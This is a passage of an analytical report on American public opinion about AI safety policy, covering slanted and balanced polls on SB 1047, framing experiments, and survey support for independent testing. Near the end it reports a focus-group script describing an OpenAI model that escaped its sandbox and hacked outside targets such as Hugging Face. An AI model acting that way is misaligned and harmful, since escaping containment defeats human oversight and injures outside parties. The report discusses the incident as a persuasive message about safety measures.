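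Next, people read that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question drew on the bill's language about penalties. Fines of that size were possible, but very unlikely for a small company. By July, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The American Prospect reported that this was more than the estimated cost of any model then known. The fines were also for breaking the law's own requirements, such as having a safety plan, which "orders from state bureaucrats" describes poorly. Respondents could not have learned this from the question, which mentioned neither the threshold nor the requirements.

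According to the last sentence, "some say" such rules could lead companies to leave, taking investment and jobs with them, and some people did say so. But the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it just by moving its offices.

The question included no argument for the bill and no explanation of its purpose, with no mention of safety tests or the disasters they were meant to prevent. Just before it, respondents had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, a very large number for a state of about 39 million people, and had answered a question about how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Zaller's model predicts that people asked about the bill right afterwards will draw on thoughts about jobs and investment, because these are fresh in their minds.

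After all this, fewer than half opposed the bill and a quarter were neutral, which is a weak result for the Chamber. Rosenblatt goes further in his summary, writing that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 could hurt innovation and jobs. None of the five questions in his memo asked about that concern, which the interviewers had themselves described to people.

Wiener called this "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Strictly speaking, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey, and callers deliver it to as many voters as they can without caring about the answers. The Chamber's pollster interviewed about a thousand people and used their answers, so this was a real survey with a slanted question. It resembles a message test that included only one side's message, and it shows which arguments might hurt the bill but not what Californians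 thought of it.

The newsletter Politico California reported the Chamber's result before the Chamber had published the full wording, which the Chamber later added without announcing it. The current rules of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, require more disclosure than that. Pollsters must name the sponsor and give the exact wording of questions, along with earlier material that could affect the answers (AAPOR, *Items for Immediate Disclosure*, 2026). Even someone who knows nothing about AI can read the Chamber's question and see that it is one-sided.

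### The institute's question

AIPI's July question described SB 1047 as a law to make companies that develop "advanced AI" conduct safety tests, and to make them liable if a model caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. What it said was accurate, but it left out the Frontier Model Division and implied that companies would face legal action only after a catastrophe. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reports that the bill, as it then stood, would also have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Businesses particularly disliked this power and the Frontier Model Division.

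Omitting the new division probably helped the bill. Later in the same interview, AIPI asked about parts of SB 1047 separately. Requiring safety measures for advanced models had 74% support and liability for catastrophic harm had 70%, but the new division had 53%, with 34% unsure.

AIPI's question included arguments from both sides. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents predicted red tape, less innovation and companies leaving the state, and worried about small developers and open-source developers, whose models anyone can download and modify. They also accused supporters of "fear mongering", which criticizes the supporters more than the bill. The question left out the objections that voters would find hardest to weigh, namely that size might be a poor guide to danger and that nobody knew which tests were informative. Like the Chamber, AIPI did not mention the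 $100 million threshold, so respondents could not tell that most small developers would be exempt.

When AIPI asked about the legislation, 59% supported it, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it. Between the two questions, the share who were not sure rose from 22% to 38%, while opposition did not rise. Apparently many people liked the description but were reluctant to tell a politician how to vote on a bill they had only just heard about.

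AIPI's later polls suggest that opinion was not closely tied to the bill's contents. In early August, 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it. On liability, 69% wanted the law to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% wanted companies to be liable only afterwards. Wiener then removed the division and sharply limited penalties for violations that had not caused harm. If voters had held firm views on these provisions and followed the changes, support should have fallen. Later that month, AIPI instead found 70% support, using a question about the bill that had never mentioned the provisions Wiener cut. The rise from July to August may be partly chance, since the first two polls had margins of error of about five points each, but there was no sign of a fall.

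### A question written by both sides

In September, AIPI director Daniel Colson and Dean Ball agreed on the wording of a poll. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together so that neither side can blame the other's method for the result.

In their first question, they said that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance from developers of large models. They also mentioned the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue, which AIPI had left out of its July question. Opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source models, which they considered essential to competition and safety research. Supporters again warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. In response, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majorities of Democrats (68%), independents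 (58%) and Republicans (53%) in support.

An informed critic helped choose the wording of the joint poll, and its result was close to AIPI's earlier ones. This counters the suspicion that AIPI could find a majority only by hiding the opposing case or having the bill's supporters write that case. It also makes the Chamber's 28% look much more like a product of its wording, since the Chamber's version left out the bill's purpose, which the joint one included.

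The joint poll tested objections that a specialist took seriously, but these may not have been the ones most likely to change voters' minds. Ball thought the danger to open-source models was a serious objection, but judging it takes some knowledge of how companies develop AI. A campaign against the bill would more likely talk about jobs, as the Chamber did, because everyone understands jobs. The order of the arguments may also have affected the result, since people read the supporters' case just before answering.

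Question wording also affected how people saw California's role. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said AI safety policy was best handled at the federal level, while 25% preferred the state. The joint poll asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only federal rules. A person could sensibly prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress did not act. Anthropic took a similar view in its letter, writing that federal rules might be best in theory but that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

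Respondents read about a hundred words on an unfamiliar bill and chose a side, so even a fair question would have measured a reaction formed during the interview. An opinion is more settled if someone already held it, would give it again a month later, and would keep it after hearing the other side's campaign. None of the published questions asked whether people had heard of SB 1047, and none of the pollsters reported interviewing the same people again. Ball said after the veto that much of the debate had taken place on Twitter and the newsletter site Substack, and that conventional media had covered it late. Many respondents therefore probably learned about the bill from the poll itself.

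These reactions can still suggest, for example, how Californians might respond to a short, balanced summary on a ballot. But they are a poor guide to how many people would be angry about a veto. In AIPI's July poll, 47% said their representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

Researchers would learn more from a jointly written question if they randomly assigned respondents to different versions of it. One group could get the joint wording, another the Chamber's, and a third the joint wording plus the $100 million threshold. Comparing the groups would show how much each change in wording affected the answers.

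### Who took which side

Voters looking for a party cue on SB 1047 would have had trouble finding a clear one. The bill's most prominent political opponents were Democrats, like its author. On 15 August, eight of California's Democratic members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against it the next day, and London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco, also objected. But most Democrats in the state legislature voted for it. Its best-known supporter from business was Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump for president that summer. Musk called the bill "a tough call" and said California should "probably" pass it.

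The companies disagreed as well. On 21 August, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The same day, OpenAI told Wiener that it opposed the bill. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) reports that OpenAI feared the bill would hurt innovation and wanted the federal government to regulate. Both companies would have had to obey the law, and companies often resist regulation whether or not it is any good, so Anthropic's cautious approval is somewhat better evidence for the bill than OpenAI's opposition is against it. But Anthropic had also secured many of the changes it wanted, which partly explains its support.

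Experts also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had worked at Google, told KQED that it would stifle open-source AI and make AI less safe. Voters could have looked into each side's interests more easily than its arguments. The American Prospect examined Pelosi's interests and found that in 2023 her household held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

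No poll measured how these endorsements affected opinion. The joint poll came closest, with a question that listed prominent people and groups on both sides. After reading the lists, 48% sided with the supporters, who included Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the majority of the state legislature, and 33% sided with the critics, who included Pelosi and Breed. The supporters' lead was 15 points, down from 37 on the first question.

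Democrats seem to have reacted more than Republicans. When another question in the same poll presented arguments without these names, 61% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans agreed more with the supporters. With the names, 50% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans did. Perhaps some Democrats followed Pelosi or recoiled from Musk. But the question with the names also gave different arguments, including the one about burdensome regulation and startups, and that could have caused the whole change. It also named politicians, scientists, companies and a trade union together, so even a randomised version could not have separated the effect of a party cue from that of an expert cue.

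A company's support for the bill may also have put people off. In Binder's May poll, 25% of respondents trusted technology companies to pay enough attention to safety when developing AI, and 66% distrusted them. People who distrust these companies might see Anthropic's approval as a sign that the bill was too weak, or be impressed that a company would accept new obligations. None of the polls tested which reaction was more common.

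### The veto and the law that followed

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether companies used them in high-risk settings. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security".

None of the polls in the table measured what voters thought of that objection, because none of the published questions explained the threshold. A large majority in YouGov's poll wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but they had read only that it covered the "most powerful AI systems", so his objection to how it chose those systems did not contradict their answers.

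In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom had convened. Newsom signed it in late September. A press release from the California State Senate says the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The law does not include the annual outside audits that SB 1047 would have required.

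The 2024 polls reveal little about how Californians would rate disclosure as a substitute for an audit, because their main questions were about tests, liability and regulators. In AIPI's early August poll, 51% thought companies should not be allowed to black out parts of their published safety plans, and 25% thought they should. The 51% wanted full disclosure, but they were not asked whether they would accept it in place of an audit.

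## Experiments on how AI risk is presented and by whom

The polls on SB 1047 differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which wording affected people's answers. Other researchers have run experiments that randomly assign people to read different accounts of AI. Most measured whether people became more worried about AI or trusted it less. Fewer measured support for a policy, and those mostly asked about environmental rules, subsidies or taxes on robots, rather than safety tests before release or outside audits.

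### Why worry about AI is not support for a test

Suppose a woman reads that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and she becomes more worried. To favour the NSA review, she also has to believe that existing rules fall short, that the NSA would find the danger and that the delay is worth it. The same article could turn her against the review if it convinces her that nobody understands AI models well enough to test them, or that only a ban would be safe.

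Some evidence suggests that these further judgements matter. In the survey data used in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people's support for legal requirements depended largely on whether they thought the European Union was regulating AI adequately. The data cannot show which view came first, since people who want stricter laws may call the present ones inadequate for that reason.

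People can also want action on a risk that they consider less likely than not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard by Soares, who co-authored a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Before the talk, 57% put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or more, but 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So at least 36% put the chance below 40% and still wanted to make reducing the risk a priority. That is reasonable, because even a small chance of extinction would justify a lot of effort.

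After the talk, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and agreement on the priority rose to 96%. The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to spend an evening on this subject are unusual. The change was concentrated among newcomers, as Zaller's model would predict. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares did not ask about any particular safety measure, so even a reliable change in these answers would be only weak evidence of a change in support for one.

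### Headlines about extinction

Critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this argument in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people online, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

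Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style similar across groups.

The extinction headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from one to five, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first study and 0.25 points higher in the third, or 7% and 6% of the scale's length. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third study, the difference was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the scale's length. This last result was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. They had registered 69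 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first study, people who read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third, their rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. Throughout, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

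These results count against the idea that reading about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or deepfakes. However, participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time, and may have to choose which risks to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, says the experiments do not settle how such warnings affect funding and regulators' attention.

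Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development and whether they supported AI policies. The article reports effects on how people rated AI's risks and benefits, which show a change in beliefs about AI, not in what people want governments to do.

### A frightening account and confidence in testing

One recent experiment measured something closer to the value of a safety test. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, for example by writing that models "think". Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans packets of seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbot-type models or recommendation systems. Each packet came in two versions, with and without human terms.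 Of those who passed a reading test, 718 had received one of these four versions.

The data favoured no effect of the human terms on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including confidence in safety testing, and were inconclusive for the other. This is useful because many critics assume such language misleads the public. But an effect that builds up over years of reading would not appear in an experiment that lasted 38 minutes on average.

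Another 97 people read a packet of articles about catastrophic risks, which Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could prevent harm. The Bayes factor for confidence in testing was about 37, so the answers were about 37 times more probable if opinion had changed than if it had not. Strangely, it was unclear whether they had become more afraid that humans would lose control of AI.

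If alarming articles do lower confidence in testing, campaigners who use similar warnings to argue for tests could make tests look useless. But the result is weaker than it looks from the Bayes factor. Hou and colleagues asked everyone the same set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set after it. If the second set was harder to answer optimistically, confidence would have seemed to drop whatever people had read. Comparing the Doomsday group's change with those of the other four groups, which answered the same two sets, would have dealt with this, but Hou and colleagues tested only whether the Doomsday group's change differed from zero.

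Even if people lose confidence in a safety measure, they might still support it. Many supporters of the Iran deal doubted that it would work but preferred it to the alternatives. A reader of the Doomsday packet could similarly conclude that tests catch only some dangers but that governments should still require them. Hou and colleagues did not ask whether readers held this view.

Distrust of AI is also a poor substitute for a question about policy, because someone who distrusts AI may want more safety tests or may expect companies to cheat on them. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 Americans short news items about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. One randomly assigned group read about AI advances and the other about advances that did not involve AI. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in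 medicine and the largest in dating. Part of the gap may come from the choice of stories, because the AI item on dating was about romance with chatbots.

### What carries over from belief to policy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, measured beliefs and support for two policies in the same experiment, so their results show how much policy support changes when beliefs change. In 2025 they surveyed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some read about how AI can save energy in buildings and help monitor the environment. Others read that AI consumes as much electricity as some countries and causes carbon emissions. A control group read nothing.

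All three questions in the table used a scale from −100 to 100, and the figures are differences from the control group in points.

| Question | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good or bad for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

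The negative text changed beliefs about the environment by 29 points but support for regulation by only five. The five-point change is uncertain because it was statistically significant in the one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues used, which counts only changes in the direction they had predicted, but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The positive text's effect on support for regulation was not significant even in a one-sided test.

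Support for subsidies rose by 15 points after the positive text, about three quarters as much as the belief did. Brodeur and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference arose because the positive text was about energy efficiency in buildings, which the subsidized equipment would improve, while the negative text was about AI in general and did not explain what regulation would do about it.

If the same holds for AI safety, a message about how a test would catch a dangerous model should raise support for testing more than a message about how dangerous AI is. People would also be least able to check that kind of message. But Brodeur and colleagues did not vary how well the text matched the policy, so the explanation is still a guess. Support for regulation also started fairly high, at 42 points above neutral, which may have left fewer people to win over.

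Every version of the text also made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by about four or five points on a 100-point scale. Perhaps they had not realised that AI could both save and waste energy. A short briefing can evidently change people's opinions while making them less sure they understand the subject.

### A scientist or a journalist

Brodeur and colleagues also randomly attributed the texts to a scientist or a journalist, which made very little difference. The positive text changed beliefs about the environment by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientist and by 20.7 when attributed to a journalist. The negative text changed them by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The two messengers' effects clearly differed on only one of the many outcomes, interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge.

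People may still care who is speaking. Both versions carried an expert cue, since the scientist was reporting research and the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. Neither messenger had an obvious stake, so Lupia and McCubbins's model would predict little difference between them. A company head or a senator might have had a very different effect.

The experiment also measured effects on policy support less precisely than effects on beliefs. The scientist's negative text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points. The average effect across both messengers was 5.4 points, so the journalist's negative text must have raised support by about three. With a little over 400 people in each group, the difference between the messengers could be due to chance, but a real difference of that size would be large compared with the effect of the text itself.

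Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an experiment that bears more directly on elite cues. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of large language models, and measured support for policies regulating AI. Their abstract describes the design but gives no effect sizes. People may also have firmer views on racial bias and automation than on safety tests, so a message's source might matter less on those subjects.

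A message can cite scientists as a group instead of naming one. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* reports two experiments in which people were told that scientists agree about AI that benefits society. The messages made people perceive more agreement. Perceiving more agreement went with more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these went with more support for AI research. The experimenters could randomly assign the message but not the hope, so the evidence for these later links is weaker than the evidence that the message changed perceived agreement. Support for research is also easier to win than support for restrictions, which burden someone. Scientists disagree on many questions about AI safety, and an honest campaigner could not send a consensus message on those questions.

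### Three politicians who did not exist

Politicians may affect opinion in ways that scientists and journalists do not. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political statements about automation and AI on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. The statements came from fictitious politicians, so that nobody would mistake them for real speeches. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two, and a control group read no statement.

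Participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiment knew little about how large language models work. When offered three descriptions and paid for correct answers, only 24% of the control group chose the right one, "prediction techniques", compared with about 33% expected from random guessing. Even so, 64% of the control group wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

Respondents also wrote down their reasons for or against intervention. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points compared with the control group.

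| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |

These effects are in the expected order, but the pattern largely disappeared when Battiston and colleagues asked which of nine policies people preferred. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, and by similar amounts. The same was true of redistribution and education. Support matched the argument more closely only for some narrower policies. Support for taxing robots was clearly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, and the optimistic and balanced statements each raised support for innovation tax credits by more than three points.

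This is the clearest randomised evidence of a gap between wanting action and wanting a particular measure. A story about lost jobs made people more likely to say that politicians should do something, but it did not raise support for constraints on technology companies any more than a story about new jobs did. Perhaps any political statement about AI makes people think some policy must be needed, and they then choose a familiar one. None of the statements was about safety testing, so the gap could be smaller for a statement about dangerous models.

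Battiston and colleagues then offered people a choice of three Change.org petitions, matching the three statements. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered willingness by about three percentage points. Battiston and colleagues state in their subtitle that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, but this estimate excludes the pessimistic statement. The other two may simply have made people less inclined to act by reassuring them or giving them reasons on both sides.

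Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% went to the website and did so. Signing is public and takes more effort than ticking a box, so someone who does not sign may still hold the opinion. But a politician cannot count on 43% of voters to act on their stated view of AI. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

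The statements also brought people's views closer together, because people reacted more to whichever statement, optimistic or pessimistic, went against their initial view of the technology. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why parties, which look for topics that divide voters, have not made AI a major issue.

That conclusion may not hold in an actual campaign. Each person read only one statement, so nobody saw two politicians disagree, and because the speakers were imaginary, people had no real leader to follow or oppose. The names of presidents and parties were a large part of the debates over missile defence and the Iran deal. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported on, Dror Walter and his colleagues found that perceptions of AI were less polarised than perceptions of climate science. Walter said that AI had not been politicised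 in the United States, "at least not yet".

### Jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

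Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, and existential risk had the lowest average score. In Trippenbach and colleagues' results, existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although they call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

Three of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation or the agency Blue State, and they argue that campaigners should talk about harms close to home. They write that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth or a danger that nobody has experienced. This may explain why people do not find the extinction messages compelling. Such messages can still have an effect, since Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of the risk.

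The test had no control group and did not measure anyone's opinion before and after, so it ranks the messages without showing which of them, if any, increased support for a safety measure. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist, pulled down the average for its theme.

The winning theme, jobs, also may not lead people to act. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So the jobs messages may have won because people agreed with them.

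Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will make AI a more important political issue, and that this will create demand for measures against its larger risks. The second step is doubtful, because a parent worried about chatbots may want age limits and a worker may want better unemployment benefits, and neither measure requires the NSA to examine models for help with biological weapons. Battiston and colleagues' experiment gives some grounds for this doubt, since their story about jobs did little to direct people towards regulation in particular. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to the NSA review, ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

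### Company heads and a real incident

The message tests that bear most directly on safety measures are also the least formal. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing.

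In the first round, the script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. A company head who warns about his own product ought to be fairly credible, but listeners may suspect that he is advertising its power or wants rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Engagious does not report whether conservatives suspected either. The script named all three men together, so the results don't show whether one was more persuasive than the others.

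For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

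People can judge an incident without trusting a forecaster, much as Goldman's novice can see whether a repaired car runs. But comparing the two rounds gives only weak evidence of the incident's effect, because other things changed too. Different groups heard the two scripts some weeks apart, the second script also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, and Engagious had replaced a weak argument about AI making people dumber with a better one about dehumanisation. To measure the incident's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear about the incident, the company heads' warnings or neither, in the same week and with the rest of the script unchanged.

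Engagious also asked about six measures proposed in the script. Under these proposals, the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would report worrying incidents and have a way to switch off AI in a crisis, and the government would tighten export controls on chips. States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres. Participants in the first round supported all six, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

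A few focus groups cannot show how common this is, and people who have just heard an argument for a list of measures may approve of the list to be agreeable. The finding does fit what people said about missile defence in 2000, when many wanted more tests but could not say what the tests would prove. It also suggests that campaigners may not need to convince people of a catastrophe before asking them to support a test. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they were more willing to accept the specific measures than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals liked the measures but expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly.

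## Independent testing of AI models and trust in those who would do it

Independent testing gives citizens someone other than the developer to believe. A citizen who does not trust OpenAI's assurance that a model is safe may accept the same assurance from an examiner the company does not control. Because they cannot check either assurance themselves, they benefit only if the examiner is more honest than the company, knows what to look for, and has seen enough of the model to find it.

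### Tests, audits and what the public sees of them

An outside examiner can look at a model or at the company that built it. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would examine models for dangerous capabilities. An Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, focuses on the companies. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the law requires leading AI companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Every year, an outside auditor must confirm that each company is following its own framework.

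An auditor can establish from records whether a company ran the tests it promised. It is much harder to determine whether those tests would have revealed a danger, and the auditor does not have to do so. A company with a weak framework could pass every year, and people who heard this might well conclude that its models were safe.

Supporters still think audits are better than disclosure alone. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without outside verification California may enforce SB 53 only against fairly egregious violations. It quotes a comparison with tobacco companies, which distorted the public's understanding even though the evidence was available. The group also complains that SB 53 sets no standards. Illinois-style audits would not fix that, because the company would still write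 the rules that the auditor applies.

People who test AI models face a different problem, limited access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, once wrote that limits on its work "prevent us from making robust capability assessments", according to the press article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. OpenAI later said it was exploring ways to share more data with testers like METR. The article also describes a policy report warning that companies could use their terms of service to ban researchers who find safety flaws, or threaten to sue them. More than 350 AI researchers and others had signed an open letter calling for legal protection of independent testers.

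Citizens who can't interpret technical results can still understand METR's complaint that it got less access than it asked for. In Goldman's terms, this part of a safety report is exoteric. If examiners had to state what they requested and what the company refused, citizens would have some basis for judging how much to trust a good result.

### Nearly nine in ten in favour

On 1 October 2026, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported that a vast majority of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety "benchmarks". The pollster's own release, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses "standards" instead, reporting that 86% supported and 9% opposed requiring companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development". Quinnipiac interviewed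 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September.

In AI, a benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run on a model, and developers routinely publish their own scores. A standard is a requirement, and a company might be allowed to certify its own compliance. Neither term implies that an outsider would examine the model. The poll is therefore strong evidence that Americans want someone other than the companies to set the requirements, but weaker evidence that they want someone else to do the testing.

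Other polls included more direct questions about testing or approval. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults that the polling firm conducted in June and paid for itself. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for AI rules, published *AI Safety Toplines* (2025). Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports a poll by AIPI, the think tank that also polled on SB 1047.

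| Poll | What people heard | For | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | Companies must prove their systems are safe before releasing them | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| AIPI for Transformer | Safety measures, and approval from a government board before deployment | 73% | 7% preferred no regulation | 20% |
| Verasight | Independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | 11% | – |
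| Quinnipiac University | Independent safety standards, even if AI development slows down | 86% | 9% | 5% |

Of these questions, only Quinnipiac's mentioned a downside, and support was still very high. But many respondents would not have seen slower development as a downside. When the same poll offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The question's wording, "even if it slows down AI development", may therefore have given most people another reason to say yes.

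More people would mind falling behind other countries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead. This suggests that people would still support testing if told it could put the United States behind China, although respondents chose between two goals in a question that did not mention testing.

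Support is also suspiciously similar for measures that do very different things. Verasight found 89% in favour of making companies publish their test results, the same share as for outside review. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is useful after something has gone wrong, while a review is supposed to prevent it. If people had weighed each measure separately, some would probably have done clearly worse than others. People seem instead to have been saying that they want AI to be safe. The way a measure is described can encourage this. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes a survey on a government-designed test "to ensure that AI models are safe", which assumes that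 the test would work.

### An experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare.

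The proposals varied in three ways. Their purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and the rules would apply either nationally or internationally. The table shows how much, in percentage points, each feature changed the chance that people chose a proposal. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

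| | Safety instead of innovation | Firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | −1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | −10.5 | −4.0 |

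Overall, the purpose of the rules mattered about four times as much as who developed them or where they applied. But the purpose is the easiest feature for a citizen to judge. Participants were told that the proposals would strengthen safety but not how, so they didn't have to consider whether the proposals would work. The experiment therefore measures how much people want safety, rather than their support for any particular way of achieving it.

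The choices may also exaggerate how strongly people felt. When respondents rated each proposal from one to seven, they scored the safety proposals only about 0.2 points higher than the innovation ones. Even the less popular features got ratings above the midpoint, so people picked safety when they had to choose but did not object to rules that promoted innovation.

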